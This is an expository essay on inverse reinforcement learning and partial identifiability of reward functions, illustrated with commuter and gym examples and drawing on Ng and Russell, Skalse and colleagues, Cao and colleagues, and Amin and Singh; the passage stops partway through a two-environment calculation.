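# Whether more evidence narrows the set of admissible reward functions

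## What it means for a reward function to fit the evidence

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent values by watching what it does. The agent might be a driver, a helicopter pilot, a shopper or an animal. Its values are expressed as a reward function, a rule that gives each state, action or outcome a number for how good it is. Engineers use the method when they can show a machine good behaviour more easily than they can write down what makes it good. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to merge into heavy traffic and learns from recordings of human drivers how they trade speed against safety.

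Economists do nearly the same thing and call it dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study that estimated Danish car owners' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then computed what they would do under lower taxes. The largest real application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

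Both fields face the problem that many reward functions usually fit the observed behaviour equally well. Researchers disagree about how far additional evidence narrows this set.

### States, actions and returns

Most of this work models a person and her surroundings as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The states are the situations she can be in. If she is travelling to work, these might include standing at home at eight o'clock or waiting on a platform for a late train. The actions are what she can do in each state. The dynamics are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. For example, boarding the train might get her to work on time nine mornings in ten. The reward function assigns a number to what happens. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

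A policy is a rule that says which action she takes in each state, possibly at random. The return of a course of action is the discounted total of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. (Reinforcement learning reserves the phrase "value function" for the expected return from a given state, which is a different object from the reward function.)

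A second way to compute a policy's return is to count how often, with discounting, the policy visits each pair of state and action, multiply each count by the reward for that pair, and add up the results. These discounted counts are the policy's occupancy. Return is then a weighted sum of rewards, so the claim that one policy does at least as well as another becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards.

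Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function, and the inverse problem is to recover the reward function from the policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal controller could recover the cost function behind it. Stuart Russell brought the question into machine learning in 1998. In his formulation, an observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of its physical environment, and must find the reward function that the agent is optimising. Arora and Doshi report two of his motives. He wanted computational models of human and animal behaviour, and he thought a reward function would transfer to new settings better than a policy, since a small change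 in the environment can spoil a learned policy while the agent's aims stay the same.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour. They began by characterising the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and called the size of that set "degeneracy". The simplest member is the function that gives zero reward everywhere. Every policy is optimal under it, so it fits any behaviour.

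### The admissible set

Behaviour constrains a reward function only if the observer assumes some link between the two, called a choice model. Without one, a person who took the worst option every day would look exactly like a person with the opposite tastes who took the best. The simplest choice model is that a person always takes the best action.

Given a choice model, each piece of evidence becomes a constraint on the reward function. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes these constraints for several kinds of evidence. If the observer assumes that a demonstrator always does the best she can, the reward functions that fit her policy are exactly those under which no other policy earns a higher return. If the observer assumes only that she comes within some margin t of the best, a wider set fits. A stated preference for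 one trip over another fits the reward functions that give the first trip at least as high a return. A more unusual statement, such as that one step is worth 80 per cent of some whole trip, also becomes a constraint.

The admissible set, also called the feasible set, contains every reward function that satisfies all the constraints. It is the intersection of the sets that the individual pieces of evidence allow, so new evidence can shrink it or leave it unchanged but never enlarge it. For the same reason, if a single wrong constraint excludes the person's real reward function, later evidence cannot bring it back.

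### Two commuters

Suppose two people each travel to work by train, bus or car, and T, B and C are the rewards a commuter attaches to these options. The first person takes the train every day. The second takes the train on 60 per cent of days, the bus on 30 per cent and the car on 10 per cent. Each person starts the next day in the same situation whichever option they take, so comparing the options requires only T, B and C.

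Assume that the first commuter always takes the best option. Her record then implies only that T ≥ B and T ≥ C. The first day establishes both inequalities, and later days add no further constraint. The bus might be almost as good as the train or far worse, and the record doesn't show whether she prefers the bus to the car. If all three rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the possible triples fill a cube. By symmetry, the train has the highest reward in a third of the cube, and that third is the admissible set.

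Ng and Russell dealt with degeneracy by choosing a reward function from the set that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. For this commuter, that would be T = 1, B = 0, C = 0. This is a reasonable tie-breaker, but her behavior doesn't show that she finds the bus and the car equally bad.

If the second commuter is a softmax demonstrator, she takes better options more often, choosing each with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward divided by a noise level. The ratio of two probabilities then depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With a noise level of 1, she takes the train twice as often as the bus, so T − B = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and the bus three times as often as the car, so B − C = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The triple (1.79, 1.10, 0) fits her record, and so does (101.79, 101.10, 100), because adding the same constant to every reward multiplies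 all the exponentials by a common factor, which cancels in the probabilities. All the triples that fit differ only by such a constant. Cao and colleagues explain this by counting. There are three unknown rewards, but the three frequencies must add up to one and so give only two independent facts, which leaves one number undetermined.

With several states, the evidence leaves one number undetermined for each state. Changing these numbers alters the reward by potential shaping, which adds the discounted number for the next state and subtracts the number for the current state.

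*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives two justifications for the softmax formula. The first assumes a person who always picks the best option but responds to passing circumstances that the observer cannot see, such as rain or a heavy bag. The second assumes a person who gets a bonus for keeping her choices varied. Under matching assumptions about scale, both produce the same probabilities in every state, so no one can tell them apart by observing choices. Machine-learning papers also use two versions of the softmax demonstrator, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy, which treat the future differently. They coincide for this commuter because her choice does not affect her future.

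Each record can also go with the other choice model, and the conclusions change a good deal.

| Record | Assumed choice model | What follows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train every day | Always takes the best | T ≥ B and T ≥ C | The size of both gaps; the order of bus and car |
| Train every day, for 300 days | Softmax, noise level 1 | With 95 per cent confidence, T exceeds B and C by at least 4.6 each | How much larger the gaps are; the order of bus and car |
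| Train 60, bus 30, car 10 per cent | Always takes the best | T = B = C | A constant |
| Train 60, bus 30, car 10 per cent | Softmax, noise level 1 | T − B = 0.69 and B − C = 1.10 | A constant |

The third row ends in equality because a person who always takes the best option and still uses all three must be indifferent between them. The first two rows have the same record, so they differ only because of the choice model. A softmax demonstrator, as in the second row, always has some chance of taking the bus, so each day without a bus ride adds some evidence, even the thousandth. After 300 days, the chance of taking anything but the train is probably below 1 per cent, so the train's reward is probably at least ln 99, or about 4.6, above that of each alternative. These gaps also depend on the assumed noise level, and would be twice as large at a level of 2.

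### More days and new kinds of evidence

"More evidence" can mean two things, with different effects. One is more observations of the same kind, such as further days of the same commuter making the same choice. Cao and colleagues separate two steps. First the observer estimates the policy by dividing the number of times the person took an action in a state by the number of times she was in that state. This estimate converges on the true policy as observations accumulate. Then the observer infers the reward function from the policy. More days improve only the estimate of the policy, not the inference from policy to reward function.

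For the second commuter, the standard error of the estimated gap between train and bus over n days is roughly the square root of 1/(0.6n) + 1/(0.3n). At 100 days that is 0.22, so a gap whose true size is 0.69 could plausibly be estimated at anything from 0.25 to 1.13. At 10,000 days it is 0.02, and the range is 0.65 to 0.74. A hundred times as many days gives ten times the precision. Since 10,000 working days is about forty years of commuting, an observer who wants that precision will in practice have to pool data from many commuters and assume that they share a reward function.

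No number of days will change the limit that the estimate converges to. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) states this limit exactly. It treats a source of data as a function that maps each reward function to the unlimited data it would produce. If two candidate reward functions give the same output, that source can never separate them, and each is called partially identifiable from it. The second commuter's reward function is partially identifiable, but the candidates that share its output differ from it only by a constant. The ambiguity is much greater for the first commuter, whose case involves no sampling error.

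"More evidence" can also mean a new kind of observation. Suppose a strike stops the trains for one day and the first commuter takes the bus. Under the same choice model, this adds the constraint B ≥ C and reduces the admissible share of the cube from a third to a sixth. Observing ten thousand ordinary mornings would not reduce it this way.

However, a new kind of observation can shrink the set only if the reward functions still in it predict different results. The softmax model already predicts that on strike days the second commuter will take the bus three times in four, because every reward function still admissible for her has the same gap of 1.10 between bus and car. Observing her during a strike would make the estimate of that gap more precise, but it would not constrain the constant any further.

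### The unanimity rule

An agent that acts on someone's behalf, such as a route planner, usually has to decide while several reward functions are still admissible. Lazzati and Metelli write that most existing methods pick an arbitrary one of these and optimise it as if it were the true one. They object that the true loss may then be very large and that nobody has estimated it. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss, which is the largest loss an option could have under any admissible reward function.

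The unanimity rule is more conservative. It lets the agent depart from the status quo only if every admissible reward function ranks the change at least as high as the status quo and at least one ranks it higher. This is the Pareto criterion from economics, with candidate reward functions in place of people. The rule favours inaction, because a single reward function that ranks a change below the status quo blocks it, however many rank it higher.

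Under such a rule, how much the agent may do depends on the extent of the admissible set. With no evidence, every reward function is admissible, and the rule forbids any change that affects what happens, because some reward function penalises exactly what the change would make more frequent. If only one reward function remains, the rule permits every improvement under that function. Between these extremes, each reward function that the evidence removes is one fewer that could block a change. The one exception is a change that only the removed function ranked higher, and that the rest rank neither higher nor lower. The rule no longer permits that change.

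Disagreement among the reward functions that fit the evidence matters more than their number. The second commuter's free constant leaves infinitely many candidates, but adding a constant to the reward raises the return of every policy by the same amount, so all of them rank every change alike. The all-zero function also blocks no change, because it ranks everything equal, though it looks damaging as an explanation. Candidates block a change when they disagree about it, as they do for the first commuter. One candidate that fits that commuter's record prefers the bus to the car and another prefers the car to the bus, so a planner may not replace the bus with the car or the car with the bus.

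The protection also depends on the accuracy of the choice model behind the set. Suppose the first commuter takes the train out of habit and would be happier driving. An observer who assumes she always takes the best option will exclude every reward function that ranks the car first, and the rule would then let a planner replace a car journey with a train journey she likes less.

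## The view that more of the same behaviour leaves a whole class of rewards standing

However long an observer watched the commuter who divides her mornings between train, bus and car, one number remained undetermined. Some researchers hold that this is the general case, and that continuing to watch the same person in the same surroundings leaves a class of reward functions, usually a wide one. Their argument rests on proofs that hold even when the observer has unlimited data and knows the right choice model, the true dynamics and the true discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue informally in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people can have different reasons for doing the same thing, so one should expect the ambiguity to be irreducible.

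### Constant rewards and potential shaping

The all-zero reward function, which Ng and Russell noticed would fit any behaviour, is one of infinitely many like it. Suppose every step earns the same reward c and the steps never end. Every course of action then has the return c + γc + γ²c + …, which adds up to c/(1 − γ). With c = 5 and γ = 0.9 that is 50 whatever the person does, so every policy is optimal. (If she could end the process herself, a positive constant would favour carrying on and a negative one would favour stopping.)

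Potential shaping does something similar to reward functions that do have preferences in them. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, and call Φ the potential. The shaped reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The proof that this changes no ranking adds up the extra reward along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which becomes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, so the two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. The same happens at every later step, so after n steps the total addition is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). As n grows, γⁿ goes to zero and only −Φ(s₀) is left. The return of every path from the same starting state therefore changes by the same amount, and any two policies keep their order.

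This argument holds for any dynamics, but it needs a convention for paths that end. If a path stops in a final state after n steps, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not shrink to zero, so the definition sets the potential of final states to zero. Constant rewards are a special case. In a process that never ends, with γ = 0.9, a potential of −50 in every state turns the all-zero reward function into one that gives a reward of 5 at every step.

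A commuter at home can drive to work or walk to the station platform, where she can board the train or take a taxi. Her decisions end when she gets to work. Suppose walking is worth −1, driving 7, boarding 10 and the taxi 9, with γ = 0.9. Walking and then boarding returns −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which is 1 more than driving. Shaping these rewards with a potential of 2 at home and 5 on the platform makes the walk worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 1.5, driving 5, boarding 5 and the taxi 4. Walking and then boarding now returns 1.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 6, still 1 more than driving. Every route from home has lost exactly 2, the potential of home, so her preferences among the routes are unchanged. The reward for the walk itself, however, has changed from negative to positive.

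### What a softmax demonstrator leaves open

Shaping proves that the class is at least this large. Skalse and colleagues found its exact extent by listing, for each kind of behaviour, the changes to a reward function that leave the behaviour the same, and proving that no other changes do.

They begin with the Q-function, which gives the expected return of taking each action in each state and then following a given policy. An observer never sees the Q-function, but a person's policy depends on her rewards only through it, so her behaviour can't reveal anything about her rewards that the Q-function doesn't determine. An action's expected immediate reward equals its Q-value minus γ times the expected Q-value of her next action. The Q-function therefore determines every action's expected reward, and the expected rewards determine the Q-function. Their Theorem 3.1 shows that the Q-function doesn't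 determine how an action's expected reward is divided among its possible next states. Moving reward between next states without changing the average is called successor redistribution.

Suppose the train is on time nine mornings in ten, and that boarding it is worth 10 on average. If the commuter doesn't mind being late, both kinds of arrival are worth 10. If she hates being late, arriving on time might be worth 11 and arriving late 1, since 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10. If she would rather be late, arriving on time might be worth 9 and arriving late 19, which also averages 10. She makes the same choices in all three cases, so observing her on more mornings can't distinguish them. If an action can never lead to some state, the reward for that transition can be any number, because it enters the average with probability zero.

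Theorem 3.3 concerns softmax demonstrators. Both versions, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy, leave open potential shaping and successor redistribution, and nothing else. The reasoning runs as follows. As with the second commuter, a softmax record fixes the differences between the options in a state and leaves open any amount that they all share. Where choices affect the future, these are differences between Q-values. So if two reward functions R₁ and R₂ produce the same behaviour, their Q-values must satisfy Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s) for some number Φ(s) in each state. The best return she can get from state s then also differs by Φ(s). Subtracting γ times the best return from the next state, to get back to rewards, gives

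average of R₂ = average of R₁ + γ × (average of Φ(s′)) − Φ(s),

where the averages run over the possible next states. That is potential shaping, up to redistribution. In the maximum-causal-entropy version a smoothed maximum takes the place of the best return, but it shifts by the same Φ(s) and the argument goes through.

In an environment with 10 states, 4 actions in each state and no terminal state, a reward function that depends on the state and the action has 40 unknown values. The policy supplies 3 independent probabilities per state, or 30 in total, which leaves 10 values free, one for each state. If rewards can also depend on the next state, there are 400 unknown values, and the same 30 probabilities leave 370 of them free.

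An observer can remove the extra 360 by requiring rewards to depend only on states and actions. Many papers do this, often as a simplification. Skalse and colleagues point out that this is an assumption about the person, and it may not hold. It fails for anyone who cares about punctuality, unless the observer records being late as a separate state.

### What a person who always takes the best option leaves open

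Someone who never takes anything but the best option shows which actions are best in each state but, as with the first commuter, not by how much. Skalse and colleagues express this as a condition on reward functions (Theorem 3.2). A reward function fits such a person if one can attach a number Ψ(s) to each state so that, for every action, the expected reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state

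- equals Ψ(s) if she takes that action, and
- is less than Ψ(s) if she does not.

The number Ψ(s) is the best return available from s under the new reward function. They call a change that meets this condition optimality-preserving.

If a commuter always walks to the station and always boards the train, choosing Ψ = 6 at home and Ψ = 5 on the platform fixes the reward for boarding at 5 and for walking at 6 − 0.9 × 5 = 1.5, as in the shaped numbers above. But the reward for taking the taxi can be anything below 5, even minus a million, and the reward for driving can be anything below 6. When the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, the same potentials fixed the reward for the taxi at exactly 4 and for driving at exactly 5.

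Every equation that a softmax demonstrator supplies becomes an inequality when the demonstrator is perfect. In the environment with 40 unknowns, the softmax demonstrator leaves 10 directions in which the rewards can move, whereas the perfect one gives 30 inequalities that let all 40 numbers move within limits. A softmax demonstrator makes a mistake less often the more reward it loses, so the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward it loses. An observer doesn't get this information from a person who makes no mistakes, and so learns less about her values than about those of someone more erratic.

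Even for this result, Skalse and colleagues need an assumption that the previous section's first commuter did not have to meet: the person takes every optimal action at least sometimes, so an action she never takes must be worse. This rules out the constant reward function, which would make every action optimal. The assumption is false if she breaks ties by habit, though they argue that this does little harm to someone who only wants a good policy, because the learned reward function will at least not make a bad action look optimal. They also assume that the way she breaks ties doesn't depend on the size of her rewards. Otherwise, the probability with which she picks one of two equally good options could in principle encode an entire reward function in its infinite decimal expansion, and an observer with unlimited data could read it off. No one thinks people do this, but the theorem has to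 exclude it.

A policy covers every state, but a real record contains only the states the person visits. For softmax demonstrators the difference is small. They try every action sooner or later and so eventually visit every reachable state, and Theorem 3.4 enlarges the class only by letting the rewards of unreachable transitions take any value. If no sequence of actions leads from a commuter's home to an airport, her record is consistent with any reward she might assign to flying.

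The difference is large for someone who always takes the best option, since she may never enter most of the states open to her. Suppose the commuter drives every morning and never sees the platform, and that driving is worth 7. Boarding the train could then be worth 1,000, as long as the walk to the station is worth less than 7 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −893. Otherwise she would have gone there. By Theorem 3.6, rewards in the states she does not visit can be almost anything, so long as the rewards for the steps leading into those states compensate. Records of this kind are among the most ambiguous of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues compare.

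### The same limit in econometrics, and the normalisations

Economists had reached the softmax result about twenty years earlier. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002, for dynamic discrete choice, that two reward functions with the same choice probabilities, dynamics and discount factor differ only by potential shaping. Cao and colleagues later proved the corresponding result for the maximum-causal-entropy model. Rewards in both results depend only on the state and action, so there is no successor redistribution, and the shaping term contains the average potential of the next state. Kang adds that the conclusion holds "regardless of how rich the data is".

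Economists mostly respond by adding a normalisation, a convention that picks one member of the class. The usual one fixes in advance the reward of one "anchor" action in each state; Kang cites Rust's 1994 handbook chapter and Magnac and Thesmar for it. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and its payoff is part of the model's specification. The log-ratios of the observed choice probabilities give each action's Q-value relative to the anchor's. Because the anchor's reward is known, the observer can write an equation for each state's value that contains only choice probabilities and dynamics. The equation has exactly one solution, and subtraction then yields all the other rewards.

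Kang stresses that fixing the anchor's value is a normalisation, not a restriction, because it rules out no preferences that the model could otherwise represent. For the same reason, no behaviour could count as evidence against the value the modeller chooses.

If the commuter is a softmax demonstrator of the maximum-causal-entropy kind with a noise level of 1, being on the platform is worth ln(e¹⁰ + e⁹) ≈ 10.31 to her. This is slightly more than the 10 for boarding because the model includes a bonus for keeping her choices varied. Walking to the station is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10.31 ≈ 8.28, against 7 for driving. She walks on 78 per cent of mornings and, once on the platform, boards the train 73 per cent of the time. All five columns below produce exactly these percentages.

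| Step | Original rewards | Shaped with potentials 2 and 5 | Driving and taxi set to 0 | Walking and boarding set to 0 | Logarithm of her choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the station | −1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Drive to work | 7 | 5 | 0 | −1 | −1.53 |
| Board the train | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −0.31 |
| Take a taxi | 9 | 4 | 0 | −1 | −1.31 |

The walk has the lowest reward of the four steps in the original column and the highest in the last. Even though she chooses between walking and driving every morning, the reward for walking can be anywhere from 8 below the reward for driving to 1.28 above it. Her record establishes how the two options compare when everything that follows from them is included, but not how much of the appeal of walking comes from the walk and how much from the train at the end of it.

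van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, allow a wider family of normalisations. The modeller fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy, and an anchor action is the special case in which the reference policy always takes that action. They suggest that knowledge of the field may guide the choice. An outside option, such as not buying anything, may reasonably be worth zero. That is sensible advice, but it is knowledge about the field, and the modeller has it before looking at the record.

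The last column of the table also comes from van der Laan and colleagues. They show that for a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, the class always includes the reward function that sets the reward for each action to the log of the probability that she takes it. This function fits her behaviour perfectly at a noise level of 1, but it only restates the record. Under it, every state is worth ln 1 = 0, so the future never affects a choice and the fit holds for any discount factor. A record of choices therefore can't show how patient she is without further assumptions, and van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as given. They also set the noise level to 1 by convention, because doubling every reward and the noise level together doesn't change her behaviour. Theorem 3.3 assumes that the observer knows both numbers, so the class is even wider for an observer who knows neither.

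They prove that the difference in return between any two policies is the same for every reward function in the class. In every column of the table, walking and then boarding returns 1 more than driving. This bears on whether the ambiguity matters for decisions, not on whether more data would remove it.

A bolder remedy restricts the reward function itself. If her rewards depend only on her state and not on her action, the class can shrink until its members differ only by a constant. Kang's condition for this is that, under the dynamics, only a constant potential produces a shaping term that is the same for all actions. Fu and colleagues tried to use this restriction in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method they published in 2017. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a learning program, while the program learns to fool the classifier. The classifier's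 score is the sum of a reward part and a potential part, in the hope of separating the two.

Kang works out that if this training succeeds completely and the dynamics are deterministic, the score equals the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities, which an observer could have obtained by counting choices. Extracting a reward from the score requires rewards that depend only on states, deterministic dynamics, a well-connected set of states that the data cover, and training that reaches its exact end point. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns. Unlike a normalisation, the assumption that rewards depend only on states can be false, as it is for the commuter if she cares how she gets to work as well as whether she gets there.

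### Larger state spaces

The limit also applies to problems with more than a handful of states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to very general spaces of states and actions, including continuous ones such as the positions and velocities of a robot arm.

Their main results concern the speed of learning and clearly separate what data can do from what it cannot. They write the reward as a weighted sum of given features and estimate the weights from n demonstrations. The squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, so a hundred times as many demonstrations cut it to a hundredth. When the model is right and the dynamics are deterministic, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

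But this error counts a mistake in the estimate more heavily the more sharply the fit to behaviour worsens in that direction. If changing the weights in some direction leaves behaviour exactly the same, the fit doesn't worsen and the error in that direction counts as zero. The guarantee of fast learning therefore holds however far off the estimate is in such a direction. With few features there may be no such direction, because no combination of the features amounts to a shaping term. In that case, the choice of features narrowed the set of admissible rewards, rather than the additional evidence.

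### People who do not discount exponentially

Every result so far assumes that a reward t steps away has the weight γᵗ. Behavioural scientists have gathered a good deal of evidence that hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight is 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k, describes people better. This weight falls steeply at first and slowly later. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) studied what behaviour reveals about a person who discounts this way.

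In the example of a gym, buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits one step later 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the first three steps have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before buying, the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy the benefits is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than going home. After buying, exercising is the immediate step, and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better. Only exponential discounting never produces such reversals.

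An observer therefore needs a view about how the person deals with them. A resolute person sticks to her original plan, so she buys the membership and exercises. A naive person makes a fresh plan at each step without foreseeing that she will drop it, so she buys the membership and goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys. Skalse and Abate define a softmax version of each type and find the exact class of rewards for the naive and the sophisticated. Each class again has one free number per state, but it has no simple formula like the one for potential shaping, so one must compute the alternative rewards backwards from the end. The results cover only environments in which every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, and the exact class for resolute people is still open.

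In one respect the ambiguity is worse here than for exponential discounters. A naive softmax demonstrator at the gym has a noise level of 1. Buying is worth 1 more to her than going home, and once she has bought, exercising is worth 1 less than not exercising. She buys 73 per cent of the time and, having bought, exercises 27 per cent of the time. These percentages would be the same if buying were worth 1, exercising −1 and the benefits nothing, because the differences in value between her options would be the same.

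These two people need very different advice. The one with the original rewards would benefit from exercise but fails to follow through, while the other likes having a membership and gets nothing out of exercise. Suppose an adviser wanted the plan that would be best if the person discounted steadily with γ = 0.9. With the original rewards, the best plan is to buy the membership and exercise, which returns −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9. With the alternative rewards, buying and going home returns 1, while buying and exercising returns only 0.1.

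Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment of this kind, whatever the person's true reward function, some other reward function gives the same behaviour but a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. The proof also requires that the discount factor γ differ from the weight she gives the next step relative to the present one, which is 1/2 in the gym example. If she instead discounts exponentially and is a softmax demonstrator, every reward function that fits her behaviour has the same optimal policies, as long as her environment stays the same. The psychological evidence describes people as hyperbolic discounters, so even a perfect record of their choices may not show what they would want on steadier reflection.

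### Whether a prior can choose the right member

An observer could still select a reward function from the class by putting a prior probability on each one or by preferring simple ones. Many working methods do this in some form.

More data of the same kind cannot change the odds between two reward functions in the same class. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the data are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two functions give to the data. As Kang observes, every member of the class gives the data the same distribution. The ratio is therefore exactly 1, for any data set of any size. Someone who thinks the commuter's original rewards nine times as likely as the shaped ones will still think so after ten thousand mornings, and someone who began with the opposite odds will still hold those. Data do change the odds between different classes, so they can correct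 a prior about which class is right.

Preferring the simplest reward function may not single one out. A common way to make simplicity precise is to prefer the reward function with the fewest non-zero entries. Every reward function that fits the commuter has at least two, and five have exactly two. In one of them she likes the train and slightly likes the walk. In another she dislikes taxis and driving, and in a third she likes the walk and dislikes taxis. Her behaviour on any morning can't distinguish between them. A different measure of simplicity might break the tie, but the choice would then depend on the measure rather than on her behaviour.

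A prior can still be right, and there is often good reason to trust one. Most people would think it very unlikely that the commuter secretly wants her train to be late. But they think so because they know other people, have heard them complain on platforms, and have been late themselves. This is a different kind of evidence from her behaviour, and any narrowing it does would not have come from watching her for more mornings.

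## The view that behaviour in varied environments identifies the reward

The theorems in the previous section concern a person whose environment stays the same. Other researchers accept those theorems and propose changing the environment. Two reward functions that predict the same behaviour under one set of dynamics often predict different behaviour under another, so on this view observing the person in the right environments removes nearly all of the ambiguity about the reward.

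Suppose an action leads to outcome x or outcome y with equal chance, and the only alternative is worth 0. If a softmax demonstrator with a noise level of 1 takes the action 73 per cent of the time, its expected value to her is 1, so the values of x and y must add up to 2. The pairs (1, 1), (10, −8) and (−8, 10) all fit, and watching her make this choice more times will not distinguish them.

Now suppose x becomes 90 per cent likely. The action is still worth 1 to a person with the pair (1, 1), who takes it 73 per cent of the time. Under (10, −8) it is worth 8.2, and the person almost always takes it. Under (−8, 10) it is worth −6.2, and the person takes it about twice in a thousand times. If the demonstrator takes it 86 per cent of the time, its average worth is 1.8, which rules out all three pairs. The equations 0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.9x + 0.1y = 1.8 have a single solution, x = 2 and y =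 0.

Identifying the reward here depends largely on how often she chooses the action. If she always took the best option, the two records would show only that the action is better than the alternative in both environments, and (1, 1) and (10, −8) would both still fit. An observer would then have to look for an environment in which her choice changes.

### Finding where a choice flips

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a person who always takes the best option and whose rewards depend only on the state she arrives in. An observer can watch her in one environment after another. They distinguish ambiguity about her rewards that experiments can remove from ambiguity that they can't. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no choice in any environment, and they prove that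 this is true of no other change. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) express the same preferences on different scales. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. They also exclude the constant reward function, which is consistent with any behaviour in any environment.

All the remaining ambiguity is experimental unidentifiability, where two reward functions both fit the behaviour observed in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or square y is too, but less so. When the experimenter moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4, the agent goes to y. With a discount factor of 0.9, that choice would mean the reward at y is at least 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, of the reward at x.

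An experimenter who can set the dynamics freely can remove all experimental unidentifiability, to any chosen precision. Amin and Singh's algorithm first finds the best state. The experimenter pairs the states and gives the person two actions in each state, one that keeps her there and one that moves her to the paired state, so her choice shows which of the two states she prefers. One environment can hold all the pairs, and each new environment halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the worst state.

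The experimenter then makes the best and worst states inescapable. In every other state, the person chooses between staying there permanently and taking a gamble that sends her to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If she takes the gamble, the experimenter raises α for that state in the next environment, and if she stays, he lowers it. At the α where her choice changes, the state is worth as much as the gamble, which is 1 − α on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. Each environment halves the range of possible values for every state at once.

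For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 20 environments: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and six for the gambles. For 10,000 states at the same precision, it takes about 34. The number grows with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the precision.

The method needs an experimenter who can keep a person in any state indefinitely and see what she would do in every state. Amin and Singh call this unrealistic, and also consider an experimenter who must choose from a fixed list of environments. For each environment, their rule finds the possible result that would remove the least volume from the admissible set, then picks the environment where that minimum is largest. An experiment never removes more volume after other experiments than it would have removed before them. They use this to prove that the rule comes close to the best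 possible plan while needing only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

They tested the idea on simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes whose walls the experimenter could move. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the best of the many variants they tried was off by more than 5, half the maximum reward, on at least one square.

### Two environments for a softmax demonstrator

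Cao and colleagues need far fewer environments, because they assume a softmax demonstrator. They begin with a formula for the reward. With a noise level of λ,

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v(s′)),

where π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, and v(s) is the best return she can get from s, including the bonus for varied choices. Her policy puts no limit on v, which supplies the one free number per state from the previous section.

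A second environment, with other dynamics or another discount factor, gives a second formula for the same R, with its own unknown returns ṽ. If two reward functions fit both records, the difference between them must equal w(s) − γ × (average of w(s′)) in one environment and w̃(s) − γ̃ × (average of w̃(s′)) in the other, for every state and action, where w and w̃ are the differences in best returns. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if these expressions can be equal for every state and action only when w or w̃ is the same number in every state. The two records then identify the reward function up to a constant. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 equations for 20 unknowns, so the condition holds as long as the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

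The commuter who can drive to work or walk to the station shows how this works. She sets out on foot on 78 per cent of ordinary mornings, a record that left the reward for the walk itself open. Suppose that during a month of strikes the station is shut on half of the mornings. She finds out only when she gets there, and a shut station ends the trip with no further reward. She now sets out on foot on 3 per cent of mornings. Let v be what being on the platform is worth to her. The two records give

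- walking − driving + 0.9v = 1.28 on ordinary mornings, and
- walking − driving + 0.45v = −3.36 during the strikes.

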